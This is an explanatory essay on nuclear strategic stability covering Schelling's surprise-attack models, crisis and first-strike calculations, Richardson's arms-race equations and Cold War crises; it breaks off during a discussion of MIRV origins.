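# Strategic stability: why a military balance must be recognised by both sides, and how arms control makes it so

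## Nuclear deterrence and what "strategic stability" means

Strategic stability is a condition in which neither of two nuclear-armed rivals has, or thinks it has, a reason to strike first or to change its forces for fear that the other will strike first. American strategists worked out the idea in the late 1950s, as the United States and the Soviet Union built bombers and missiles with which each could wreck the other within hours. Governments have since used the term in arms treaties, military doctrine and disputes over missile defence, often without defining it.

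### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to punish it. Criminologists used the term long before it entered nuclear policy. Wilson (2025), a historian of science at Harvard, credits Senator Brien McMahon, who had run the Justice Department's criminal division in the 1930s, with bringing it into the nuclear debate in September 1951. Three years later, the political scientist William Kaufmann added that the threat must be credible, meaning that the deterrer must have the means to carry it out and must plainly intend to.

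Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, but an attacker may be able to destroy the weapons needed to retaliate. Strategists therefore distinguish a first strike, which opens the nuclear exchange, from a second strike, which is retaliation with the weapons that survive. They call weapons or plans aimed at the rival's nuclear forces "counterforce". A force is survivable if enough of it would remain after a counterforce attack, and a state has a second-strike capability if it could absorb such an attack and still do unacceptable damage in return.

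The classic statement of why this matters is *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), written at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked largely for the US Air Force. It disputed the view, held by most commentators of the day, that two nuclear powers would deter each other more or less automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Russian attack would still be madness. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Even with the bombers at ten separate bases in very strong shelters, the chance of any one of them surviving so large an attack was about one in a million.

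Survival was only one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. A retaliatory force has to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents. It has to survive the attack, and someone has to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons then need enough range to reach enemy territory, and they have to get past the air defences and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. A system that clears one hurdle easily may fail at another. Wohlstetter thought submarines carrying the new Polaris missile would be hard to find and so likely to survive, but hard to reach with an order after an attack on the communication centres.

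When both rivals have a second-strike capability, they are mutually vulnerable, because each can devastate the other whoever strikes first. For much of the Cold War, American officials openly endorsed this condition as stabilising. An uncomfortable implication, which National Institute for Public Policy (2021) sets out critically, is that missile defences and even civil-defence shelters count as destabilising, since they might weaken the retaliation on which safety is thought to depend.

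### Where the idea came from

Around 1957 surprise attack became the central worry of American nuclear planning. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, the Gaither committee, a government panel that reported in November 1957, expected that within 12 to 20 years each superpower would be able to annihilate the other, with real dangers of misjudging whether an attack was under way. When the panel reported, the Air Force had up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert. The alert protected the bombers, but they might also take off in response to a false alarm. In April 1958 John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, asked whether the Soviets might mistake such a flight for a real attack and launch their own weapons.

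That spring the economist Thomas Schelling wrote a short paper on this danger, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958). He asked whether two sides that both preferred peace could still end up at war because each one's fear increased the other's. The paper gave the word "stability" its lasting meaning in nuclear strategy. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, examined the mathematics and found a source for the idea other than game theory or the logic of deterrence itself, which most later writers had assumed.

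Schelling had trained in the 1940s as a Keynesian macroeconomist, building models in which quantities such as national income and total demand affect each other until they settle. An equilibrium in such a model is stable if a disturbance dies away and unstable if the disturbance grows, as when a pencil balanced on its end starts to tip. The surprise-attack paper began with a game-theory model that did not produce the spiral Schelling had described in words. He replaced it with a model in which each side adjusts to the other, and tested it with the same condition, in much the same words, as the economic papers of a decade earlier. He never saw the connection, even when Wilson asked about it.

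Schelling's paper did not discuss protecting retaliatory forces. Schelling hardly knew the literature on that subject yet, and even suggested that both sides might do better to scrap their warning systems, which was quite contrary to RAND's thinking. Wohlstetter had been urging the protection of bombers for years without speaking of stability. After Schelling's paper circulated at RAND, Wohlstetter used the word in lecture notes, and in September 1958 pencilled into a draft that devising "a stable equilibrium" took ingenuity. Schelling then came to RAND, learned the distinction between first and second strikes, and by December was writing that the situation is stable when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back by striking first. From then on, strategists treated stability and the secure second strike as one idea.

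A borrowed idea can still fit, and nothing in Wilson's account shows that protecting submarines and silos fails to reduce the temptation to strike. The account is, however, evidence against the claim that strategists simply discovered stability as a property of the weapons. It also shows that in Schelling's model, stability was a property of how two sides' estimates of each other interact. Hardened silos entered the discussion later, though the later shorthand hides this. Wilson is more critical in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), arguing that strategists used the concept flexibly, often to justify weapons policies they preferred for other reasons. That is a good reason to insist on a definition before accepting a claim that a weapon is "destabilising".

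### Arms control as cooperation between enemies

Meanwhile the two governments had tried talking at a conference of experts from East and West, which opened in Geneva on 10 November 1958. American officials had prepared for what the Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) called "discussions (not negotiations)". The Soviet side wanted to discuss foreign bases and cuts in conventional forces. The American delegate kept to technical matters and, as a Soviet broadcast recorded by the CIA (1958) complained, would speak only of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack, never of "preventing" it. The delegations never agreed on an agenda and adjourned on 18 December with no date to resume. That day, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Conference at Geneva*, the Soviet deputy foreign minister Vassily Kuznetsov accused the West of using the talks to prepare a surprise attack,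 because the control posts it wanted on Soviet soil would gather military information. The charge was propaganda, but an inspector who can confirm that missiles are not about to be launched does also learn where they are.

The conference failed, but it changed how people thought about arms control. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, attributed much of the recent shift to the attention that surprise attack had received. *Strategy and Arms Control*, published by Schelling and Morton Halperin in 1961, gave the new view its standard form. It defined the essence of arms control as recognising a common interest and the possibility of "cooperation even between potential enemies with respect to their military establishments". The political scientist Jervis points out in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that even hardened cold warriors accepted that the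 superpowers shared some interests. The surprising claim was that they shared interests in military policy, where their conflict looked most complete. If Soviet missiles are safe from attack, Moscow has less reason to fire them early in a crisis, which makes Americans safer too. Jervis adds that the early arms controllers rarely said this outright.

Arms control in this sense differs from disarmament, and the two can lead to opposite policies. A disarmer wants the lowest possible ceiling on missiles. But a state that needs some minimum number of its missiles to survive an attack may be safer under a higher ceiling, because a small force is easier to wipe out. Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that worry about surprise attack leads to "a downright reversal" of the disarmer's answer on a question like this. Arms controllers also argued that in a disarmed world the first state to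 rearm would gain a large advantage. Wilson finds this argument suspiciously convenient for people with ties to weapons laboratories and contractors. It may have been convenient for them, but that doesn't make it false.

### Three senses and a definition

More than fifty years after Schelling's paper, "strategic stability" still had no agreed meaning. Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense in the talks on New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, distinguished three uses of the term. In the narrowest, it means the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first and to build up nuclear forces. In a broader use, it means the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. In the broadest, it means a regional or global order in which states live together peacefully and harmoniously. People who use the term in different senses can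 therefore argue without disagreeing on substance. If two nuclear powers with invulnerable submarines fought a border war, for example, strategic stability would have collapsed in the second sense but might survive in the first.

Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports Warner's distinctions and then proposes an even narrower definition. Two nuclear rivals have a stable relationship when neither "has or perceives an incentive" to change its force posture for fear that the other would use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Force posture covers what weapons a state has, where it keeps them and how ready they are, and Acton also counts using them as a change of posture.

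Because the definition says "has or perceives", an imaginary incentive breaks stability just as a real one does. Some of America's potential adversaries fear that precise conventional missiles could destroy their nuclear forces on the ground and that missile defences would then intercept the few weapons left. Acton counts these fears as relevant to stability whether or not they are technically justified, because a frightened government acts on what it believes. A state's inability to disarm its rival therefore makes the relationship stable only if the rival believes in that inability. The definition also counts a real weakness that nobody has noticed, because someone may notice it later and act on it.

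Acton's other departure concerns time. The usual definition adds together crisis stability, the absence of pressure to strike first during a crisis for fear of being struck, and arms-race stability, the absence of pressure to add or improve weapons for fear that the rival would gain by striking first. Acton argues that these are one phenomenon at different speeds. A government that fears a first strike can do several things about it, and which of them it does depends largely on how long it has:

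- Within minutes or days it can fire first, which no state has ever done for this reason, or raise its alert. In October 1969, at the height of a border crisis with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put China's nuclear forces on alert for fear of an imminent Soviet attack.
- Within months it can move weapons that it already has. Nikita Khrushchev learned in early 1962 that the Americans had studied a first-strike plan during the previous year's Berlin crisis, and this was part of what led the Soviet leader to send missiles to Cuba.
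- Over years it can build. Every nuclear-armed state, Acton noted in 2013, had mobile land-based missiles or missile submarines or both, presumably in large part because they are harder to hit.

A step that eases a problem on one timescale can cause a problem on another. The Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba to ease a weakness in its own position, and this led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

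Cold War analysts often measured first-strike stability, the part of crisis stability that depends only on the technical features of the two forces, such as missile accuracy and silo hardness. Acton considers it necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability, because emotion, bad advice and miscalculation also shape a decision to strike, and analysts could not include these in their equations.

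Acton's definition has been criticised most for what it leaves out. If a country losing a conventional war fires a nuclear weapon to stop the enemy's advance, Acton wouldn't call that catastrophe instability, because fear of a nuclear first strike didn't cause it. He defends this distinction on practical grounds: better warning and safer missiles help reduce the fear of being struck first, but a losing army's temptation to use nuclear weapons needs a different remedy, such as a more even conventional balance. Treating the two dangers as one would also hide cases in which reducing one increases the other.

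A more basic objection is that wars come from politics and not from the characteristics of weapons. Acton grants this, and claims only that once a crisis has begun, for whatever reason, nobody should feel pressure to shoot first. That answers the objection, but *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) raises another, that historians have found little evidence that accident, surprise or arms racing was the main cause of any modern war, including the First World War, which the early strategists took as their model. If wars rarely start in these ways, preventing them from doing so is worth less than advocates of strategic stability suppose. It is hard to say how much less, because no two states with large nuclear arsenals have fought a war.

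### Peace, parity and deterrence

Stability in the narrow sense is distinct from related ideas such as peace or good relations, though it is easy to confuse them. In 1963 Washington and Moscow reached an unspoken settlement over Europe, under which the United States would keep West Germany from getting its own nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would drop its demands on West Berlin. Gavin points out that the United States had an overwhelming and perhaps militarily usable nuclear superiority at the time. Relations then broke down in the later 1970s, after the SALT agreements of 1972 had supposedly made the balance stable.

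Nor does stability require parity, or equal numbers. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a university course page, gives a simple measure. Let D₁ be the damage the United States could do by striking first and D₂ the damage it could do after absorbing a Soviet attack, with d₁ and d₂ the same quantities for the Soviet Union. Instability is then

(D₁ − D₂) × (d₁ − d₂),

the product of what each side loses by waiting. Suppose two equal forces sit in the open, so that each could do 100 units of damage by striking first but only 10 by striking second. The product is 90 × 90, or 8,100, which is parity at its most dangerous. During the early American monopoly the Soviet Union could do no damage either way, so the second bracket is zero and the measure comes out as perfectly stable. Acton's definition would not let the monopoly off so lightly, because a Soviet Union without a bomb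 had an excellent reason to build one. The measure captures only the pressure for both sides to shoot first.

Deterrence is the hardest idea to separate from strategic stability, since a secure second strike serves both. The two aims conflicted over Western Europe, where the Soviet bloc had the larger conventional forces. Some American strategists wanted the ability to destroy enough Soviet missiles in a first strike to limit the damage to the United States, because they believed Moscow would then be more afraid to invade an ally. They knew that this gave Moscow a reason to fire first in a crisis, but accepted the risk to strengthen deterrence. One of them, Colin Gray, wrote that the United States "cannot afford the crisis stability that precludes first use". Jervis answered that the risk was unnecessary. He argued that any war in Europe might run out of control, and that this prospect would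 deter Moscow even if Soviet forces were perfectly safe from a first strike.

Both sides of that dispute were arguing about what Soviet leaders would believe. Acton also made beliefs part of the definition by including "or perceives", but that phrase covers each government's beliefs separately. Two rivals might each feel safe for now based on private estimates that contradict each other, without either knowing how the other sees the balance. Does stability then depend only on the forces, or also on what the rivals jointly understand about them?

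## Crisis stability: when fear of attack becomes a reason to attack

Schelling's paper on surprise attack begins with a householder who comes downstairs at night with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would be glad for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. The burglar may even shoot because he thinks the householder suspects him of wanting to. Schelling noted that the problem does not require enemies, since business partners face it when they suspect each other of planning to run off with the joint funds. He wanted to know whether a temptation too small to cause an attack by itself could grow large enough to cause one as each side considered what the other feared.

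### The choice between waiting and striking

Suppose two nuclear powers, A and B, must each decide whether to wait or strike, without knowing what the other has decided. The table gives the results for A, with losses as negative numbers. B's results are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0 | −100 |
| A strikes | −40 | −70 |

Neither side is an aggressor here, since both do best if nobody strikes. A loses 40 even if its first strike succeeds, because some of B's weapons survive and B fires them.

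Let p be the chance, in A's judgment, that B will strike. If A waits, its expected result is −100p. If A strikes, its expected result is −70p − 40(1 − p), or −40 − 30p. Striking is therefore the better choice when

−40 − 30p > −100p, which means p > 4/7, or about 0.57.

Schelling's general formula gives the same answer by comparing two mistakes. A ends up 40 worse off if it attacks a rival that would have waited, and 30 worse off if it waits while the rival attacks. A should therefore strike when the odds that the rival will attack, p/(1 − p), exceed 40/30.

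A government that puts the danger at 40% should therefore wait, losing 40 on average instead of 52. Suppose that both forces become more vulnerable, so that a first strike destroys nearly everything the victim could fire back and the attacker loses only 10. The threshold for striking falls to 25%. At the same 40%, A now loses 34 on average by striking and 40 by waiting, so it should strike, although its opinion of B has not changed. If instead both forces could survive any attack and retaliate in full, A would lose 100 by striking whatever B did, and could never do better by striking than by waiting. This is why strategists are interested in a secure second strike.

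In both versions of the table, each side does best to match what the other is going to do. "Both wait" and "both strike" are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. The forces determine how strongly each side can suspect an attack before waiting stops being its best choice, but they do not determine which equilibrium occurs. A government that had no idea what its rival would do, and so gave even odds, would wait under the first set of numbers and strike under the second. Stability in this model therefore depends on both the forces and each side's expectations about the other.

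### Whether fear feeds on itself

The example takes p as given. Schelling meant his first model to make p rise by itself, and it did not.

He gave each player a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking when it should not, whether through madness, accident or a secret preference for war. He valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, falling victim to one at −0.5 and simultaneous attack at 0. With these values, a player does better to strike if the other's chance of attacking is above one half. When each side has a 20% chance of attacking wrongly, holding back is worth 0.64 and striking is worth 0.4, so both hold back and each side's chance of attacking stays at 20%. If one side's chance is 80% and the other's is still 20%, the more reliable side strikes in self-defence. The unreliable side would still have preferred peace, but it expects the attack and strikes too, which makes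 war certain.

Either the basic danger is enough to make one side shoot, or it isn't and both sides can see that, in which case further rounds of "he thinks I think" add nothing. This conclusion requires both players to know the same two figures, and each to know that the other knows them. Schelling remarked that if the burglar and the householder could talk and check each other's understanding, they could agree not to shoot, and neither would have a reason to cheat.

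The same model implies that a government can gain by weakening its own ability to surprise the enemy. If B is somewhat unreliable, A's power to catch B unprepared adds to A's temptation to attack, and B knows it. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

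To model fear that feeds on itself, Schelling had to change how the players respond. A nervous man who sees a gun becomes somewhat more likely to shoot, rather than making a clear choice about whether to do so. Governments' warning systems can have the same effect. They can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse, and for a given expenditure, guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. A government that grows more afraid of attack will order its officers to act on weaker evidence, which raises the chance of a false alarm and a mistaken "retaliation". Its rival sees the increased danger and does the same.

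An invented example shows how this can multiply. Each side begins with a 2% chance of attacking by mistake, and adds to that 2% half of the chance it sees in the other. Both chances rise to 3%, then 3.5%, and eventually settle at 4%. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 20%. If each adds all of it, they keep rising and never settle. In Schelling's equations too, the process settles only if the product of the two sides' reactions is less than one.

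Even if their mutual fear stops growing, both sides are worse off than if they had agreed to demand better evidence before attacking, though each has reasoned correctly about its own danger. Schelling saw that such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because a rival cannot observe the important part of a warning system, which is the instruction about how sure to be before acting. If one side breaks the agreement, the result may be a war, and complaining afterwards would be useless. He thought the two sides might do better to improve their warning equipment, and that it might make sense for the richer side to pay for some of the poorer side's equipment.

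### Measuring the temptation

The losses in the table were invented, but American analysts tried to calculate real ones. *Stability*, a secret American paper written in October 1958, contained a mathematical model of a surprise missile attack and the retaliation to it, for use in judging inspection proposals. By the late 1980s the best-known work of this kind came from RAND. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared how badly a country would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike. Kent and Thaler developed the method further a year later in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*.

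An exchange model of this kind simulates the war twice, with a different side striking first each time. In each run it estimates how many of the victim's weapons survive and how much damage they do in return. If a side does far worse by going second than by going first, it has a reason to strike first in a crisis.

A simplified calculation shows how the incentive to strike first can depend on the number of warheads per missile, even when the number of missiles stays the same. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, each missile carries ten warheads, and one warhead has a 70% chance of destroying a silo. Two warheads per silo raise the chance to 91%. The attacker can then destroy about 91 of the rival's missiles with only 20 of its own, leaving it with 80 missiles against about nine. If each missile carries only one warhead, the attacker has to fire all 100 missiles to hit 50 silos with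 two warheads each. It destroys about 45 missiles and has none left, while the rival still has about 55.

Halving the ten-warhead forces would not improve stability. Ten missiles would destroy about 45 of the rival's 50, leaving four or five for retaliation instead of nine. Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the actual forces of 1988, but they likewise warned that cuts alone might make matters worse, because the types of weapon and how they were based mattered more than the totals. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, again judged the balance robust, but added that nationwide missile defences built in competition with the other side's missiles would generally weaken it.

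A decision to strike depends on more than these calculations. Yost (2011), in *Strategic Stability in the Cold War*, quotes the 1988 study as naming two conditions that together create pressure to strike: the leader's perception that the enemy is likely to strike, and how much worse it is to strike second. An exchange model estimates the second condition but not the first, which is p in the example above and which nobody can calculate from missile accuracy.

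The result also depends on what the analyst assumes leaders care about. Jervis pointed out that a first strike will almost always look good to a government that judges the outcome by surviving warheads, because missiles with many warheads can destroy more warheads than they use up and because command centres are vulnerable. The same strike has almost no appeal to a government that expects all-out war to ruin its country in any case. Two analysts could therefore enter the same forces into the same model and disagree about whether the balance was stable.

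A crisis can also change what leaders believe about their own forces. In *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations*, written in the late 1980s, Hermann described how a president who had felt secure in peacetime might learn during a crisis that important units were out of service, or that a war plan did not fit the situation. Subordinates might have known about the fault for years. Meanwhile the other side's precautions could look like preparations for an attack, and tired officials might start to treat the worst case as the likely one. At RAND, Davis (1989) approached the problem through models of how people decide, in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*.

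Acton also notes that the models usually assumed a frightened state would launch a massive attack on the enemy's nuclear forces. It might well prefer to fire one or a few weapons to scare the enemy into backing down, especially since only Russia has anything approaching the ability to launch a massive attack of this kind against the United States. Acton does not think these omissions justify abandoning the concept of stability, and he is right to separate the concept from the models. But because of the omissions, a reassuring figure from an exchange model is not enough to conclude that neither side will strike.

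### When a first strike can happen at all

The two-by-two table may exaggerate the danger, because it gives each side only two choices. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) identifies four general conditions that together guarantee that no player in a game strikes, even when striking first carries an advantage. A first-strike advantage can therefore make a crisis unstable only if at least one of these conditions fails.

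Adding a third choice to the example, backing down, shows how an advantage in striking first can exist without tempting either side. Suppose that conceding the dispute gives A a payoff of −20 and reliably ends the crisis. A's best possible result from a nuclear strike is −40, so a frightened A would rather concede than strike. B can work this out, so it has less reason to fear A, and the same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. Going first still has an advantage, since −70 is better than −100, but neither side has a reason to use it.

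The argument fails if A thinks that B will attack even after a concession, or that B will not learn of the concession in time. It also fails if A would lose less by striking first than by conceding, as it would with the −10 of the vulnerable case. So a crisis is dangerous when a government believes that nothing it does can prevent war. In 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn similarly ranked crisis instability low among the possible causes of war, in a passage quoted by Jervis. Kahn expected leaders in conscious control of events to draw back and accept the risk of waiting. Jervis replied that a great deal depends on whether leaders have that control. He also thinks that formal analyses like Powell's neglect psychological processes that matter in a crisis. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that any first-strike advantage is dangerous.

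### Fear in practice: plans and alerts

No state has fired nuclear weapons for fear of a nuclear attack, so the evidence must come from plans and alerts. The plans closely fit Schelling's description. According to Acton, Soviet war planning in the 1960s relied entirely on striking before an American attack could land, partly because Moscow was convinced that the Americans planned to do the same. Early American plans did rely heavily on pre-emption, and Acton doubts that the United States has ever given up the option.

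When a government disperses its bombers, submarines and mobile missiles during an alert, it makes them harder to destroy but also readies them for use. The other side may not be able to tell which it intends.

Most accounts of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 have assumed that Soviet nuclear forces stayed off alert. Acton cites Pentagon documents from 1962 and 1963 that indicate a Soviet alert on 24 October, and a secret American study of 1981 that mentions an alert of Soviet submarines. These are American observations of Soviet forces, so even if they are accurate, they do not show why Moscow gave the order. Yost warns that historians cannot check Soviet officials' recollections of the crisis against Soviet documents.

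The American side of the same crisis is a harder test for the model. By one estimate that Yost reports, the United States had at least nine times as many deliverable warheads as the Soviet Union, so a first strike should have been as tempting as it ever would be. John F. Kennedy chose a naval quarantine instead, telling congressional leaders that an attack could bring a missile barrage and kill many millions of Americans. In the terms of the example, even an overwhelming advantage had not reduced the expected losses from striking first far enough. According to Jervis, Kennedy worried towards the end less about Nikita Khrushchev's intention than about human error. A Soviet officer in Cuba had shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. Schelling had included this kind of unintended attack in his first model as a fixed chance.

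China's alert of October 1969 is the clearest case of fear causing an alert. Lin Biao expected a Soviet attack that never came. China's arsenal was tiny compared with the Soviet one, so a Chinese first strike could hardly have reduced Soviet retaliation. A state in that position has every reason to protect its weapons and almost none to fire them first, so the model would predict an alert without a strike.

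The United States has reacted in the same way. In August 1978, two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the East Coast, where their missiles could reach American bomber bases with less warning. The Air Force raised the alert at five bases and then flew planes elsewhere.

Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, is the most disputed case. East-West relations were very bad, and some Soviet leaders mistakenly thought the West might be preparing to attack. The exercise ended on 11 November with a simulated order to launch nuclear missiles at Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. Acton says only that the Soviet Union "may have alerted some of its nuclear forces". The historian Gordon Barrass found that Soviet military intelligence was not alarmed by the order because it knew it was monitoring an exercise. Yost relies on Barrass and concludes that Moscow was not on the verge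 of pre-emption.

These accounts are compatible, since a government can ready some of its forces as a precaution without intending to fire them. The fears of the elderly men in the Politburo may also have differed from what intelligence officers knew. But Barrass's evidence counts against the popular story that the exercise almost started a nuclear war.

The 1969 and 1978 cases show that fear of attack leads governments to raise their alert. Schelling's spiral also requires one side's alert to frighten the other into striking, which didn't happen in any of the four crises. Four crises are too few to show that it can't happen, but they suggest that either p stayed below the threshold even when leaders were badly frightened, or leaders always saw some alternative to striking.

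### Whether weapons or politics cause wars

The historians' objection that modern wars have seldom begun through accident or surprise largely concerns two cases. The early strategists believed that in July 1914 the European powers had mobilisation plans that rewarded speed, so each mobilised for fear of falling behind, and a war that nobody wanted followed. They saw Pearl Harbor as the "bolt from the blue", a surprise attack on an unprepared fleet.

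*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* disputes both readings. Most historians now think the war of 1914 resulted from deliberate political choices that railway timetables and weapons did not determine. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that strategists, including Schelling, drew the wrong lessons about generals and runaway military machines, when they should have asked what the governments could have done politically. Before Pearl Harbor, the United States had been demanding that Japan leave its alliance with Germany and Italy, give up its gains in South-East Asia and abandon its holdings in China. Both governments understood that these demands made war very likely. The Americans expected an attack, but they thought it would come in the Philippines and were surprised when it came at Pearl Harbor.

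The dispute over 1914 is not entirely closed. Jervis called the history "quite ambiguous", but he also found it hard to name a single inadvertent war, meaning one in which both sides, just after it started, would have preferred to return to the prewar situation. The older reading of 1914 may have done some good in 1962. Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, which described that summer as one of miscalculation, had deeply impressed Kennedy, and he told his brother that he would not push the Russians "an inch beyond what is necessary".

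Critics have made the same objection to the nuclear models. In 1988 Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter rejected strategic stability because they thought it attributed war mainly to a mistaken fear of being attacked. Wohlstetter himself had done much to make strategists worry about vulnerable bombers. Yost argues that the models treated the characteristics of weapons as decisive when politics mattered more. He thinks Washington and Moscow stayed at peace because they feared that any clash might become a nuclear war, not because their forces met an analyst's standard. He allows that secure second-strike forces may have helped from the late 1960s onward. This is a larger concession than it looks, because the fear he credits with keeping the peace depended on each side believing that the other's weapons would survive to be used.

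Acton replies that stability concerns only the pressure to shoot first once a crisis has begun. The reply draws on Jervis, who observed that the arms controllers did not worry about the vulnerability of British missiles to an American strike. It succeeds against Prowse and Wohlstetter, but it does not answer the historians' point that wars rarely begin from such pressure. Jervis accepts much of that point. He thinks the arms controllers took the political context for granted and may have exaggerated both the danger of crisis instability and the peace that technical measures could bring.

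He also shows how politics enters the calculation. The usual formula compares striking first with striking second and leaves out the value of peace. In the first version of the example, peace was worth 0 and the threshold was 4/7. Suppose A expects to decline so badly that continued peace is worth −20 to it. Striking a rival that would have waited now leaves A only 20 worse off than peace would have, and the threshold falls to 0.4 without any change in the weapons. A government content with peace may hold back in a crisis even when the forces on each side give it good reason to strike. Japan in 1941 was much more like the declining A than like the burglar on the stairs, since the peace on offer required it to give up most of what it had conquered.

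Politics therefore affects both p and the value of peace, while weapons affect what a state stands to lose by striking or by waiting. Jervis adds that politics and weapons can affect each other over a longer period than a crisis. Arms controllers concentrated on pre-emption, in which a state strikes because it thinks an attack is imminent, and so paid less attention to preventive war, in which it strikes because its rival seems to be eroding its security year by year.

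## Arms-race stability: when one side's weapons call forth the other's

A government that sees its security eroding can build weapons instead of going to war. Arms-race stability means that neither side feels pressure to build weapons for fear of a first strike. It is hard to achieve because whatever a frightened government builds may frighten its rival.

The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). A group with no authority above it acquires power to protect itself. Its neighbours then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, so the group needs still more power. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe.

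Jervis illustrated this with the British and German navies before the First World War. Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, but no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was right about the purpose of the German fleet but overlooked that Britain could seize Germany's colonies and trade in any quarrel, as the Germans knew. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy inevitably threatened other states that had trade or colonies to lose.

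The dilemma is less severe for a state that could survive being cheated or surprised. Such a state can wait for clearer evidence of a threat and need not match every increase in its rival's arms. A secure second strike should therefore help calm an arms race as well as a crisis. But, as Jervis notes, here too the effect depends on how vulnerable leaders feel.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also did major work on weather and turbulence, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His arms-race model follows the arms of two countries, x for A and y for B:

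dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt is the rate at which A's arms grow. The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms, and k measures how strongly A reacts. Richardson called ax "fatigue", because the burden of the arms A already has slows further growth. The constant g is "grievance", the hostility that would lead A to arm even if B had no weapons, and a negative g represents goodwill. The constants l, b and h are B's equivalents of k, a and g.

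The arsenals stop changing when both rates are zero. If ab > kl, they return to this resting point after any disturbance, because the countries' self-restraint (a and b) outweighs their reactions to each other (k and l). If ab < kl, each increase provokes a large enough response to keep both arsenals growing without limit. When a and b are both 1, the condition for stability becomes kl < 1, the same as in Schelling's model of mutual fear.

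Suppose that a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 10. Then ab is 1, which is greater than kl at 0.25, so the rivalry is stable. At the resting point, x = 0.5y + 10 and y = 0.5x + 10, so x and y are both 20.

If each side believes the other has 50 percent more arms than it really has, A reacts to 1.5y instead of y, which has the same effect as raising k from 0.5 to 0.75, and B makes the same mistake. Both sides then settle at 40, twice the previous level, although neither has become more hostile. If each believes the other has 2.5 times its real arms, k and l rise in effect to 1.25 and their product to about 1.56. That is more than ab, so misjudgement alone has made a stable race unstable, with no level at which it settles.

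One side's mistake also changes what the other builds. If A thinks B's arsenal is 2.5 times its real size, A settles at 60 and B at 40, even though B's estimates are perfect.

Military planners have a reason to overestimate the other side's forces. Robert McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as US Secretary of Defense, argued that security "depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". That is sensible advice for one government, but if both follow it, each reacts to a larger force than the other actually has.

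Slow reactions can also destabilise an arms race, and governments need time to gather intelligence, approve spending and build factories. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, calculate how long the delay can be before a stable pair of countries becomes unstable. For the numbers above, their formula gives about 1.05 units of time. One unit is the time in which fatigue alone would shrink an arsenal by about 63%. With a longer delay, both sides keep correcting for a situation that has already changed, and the swings in their arms levels grow. If each side also overestimates the other by half, the limit falls to about 0.90. The result assumes that governments react as late to their own burden as to the rival's arms. If only the reaction to the rival is late, ab > kl is still enough for the race to settle.

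Adding a third country can also upset the balance. Suppose that each of three countries reacts to each of the others with a strength of 0.6, while fatigue (a and b) stays at 1. Any two of them alone would reach a balance, because 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36, which is less than 1 × 1. With all three arming, each has a combined reaction of 1.2 to the other two, which is more than fatigue can offset, so the race never ends.

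Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, warns against confusing a stable solution to Richardson's equations with strategic stability. Two arsenals might stop growing at levels where either side could destroy the other's weapons on the ground, while a runaway race might end in bankruptcy instead of war. Richardson said the equations showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

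### A race that makes war less likely

A measure that improves crisis stability can also weaken arms-race stability. Suppose that A, worried about its silos, builds a large fleet of missile submarines. The submarines secure A's second strike, which should calm a crisis. But B's planners see many new warheads that can reach their country. If they suspect that A means to use the warheads against B's missiles, they will want more missiles too.

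Such a suspicion would have had some basis in the 1960s. In November 1964 the Pentagon told the US Navy to design its next submarine missile, later named Poseidon, to carry several warheads, and made the ability to destroy hardened targets a development goal. In *The Origin of MIRV*, the arms-control researcher Milton Leitenberg adds that few people even inside the programme seem to have realised how far this could change the missile's purpose.

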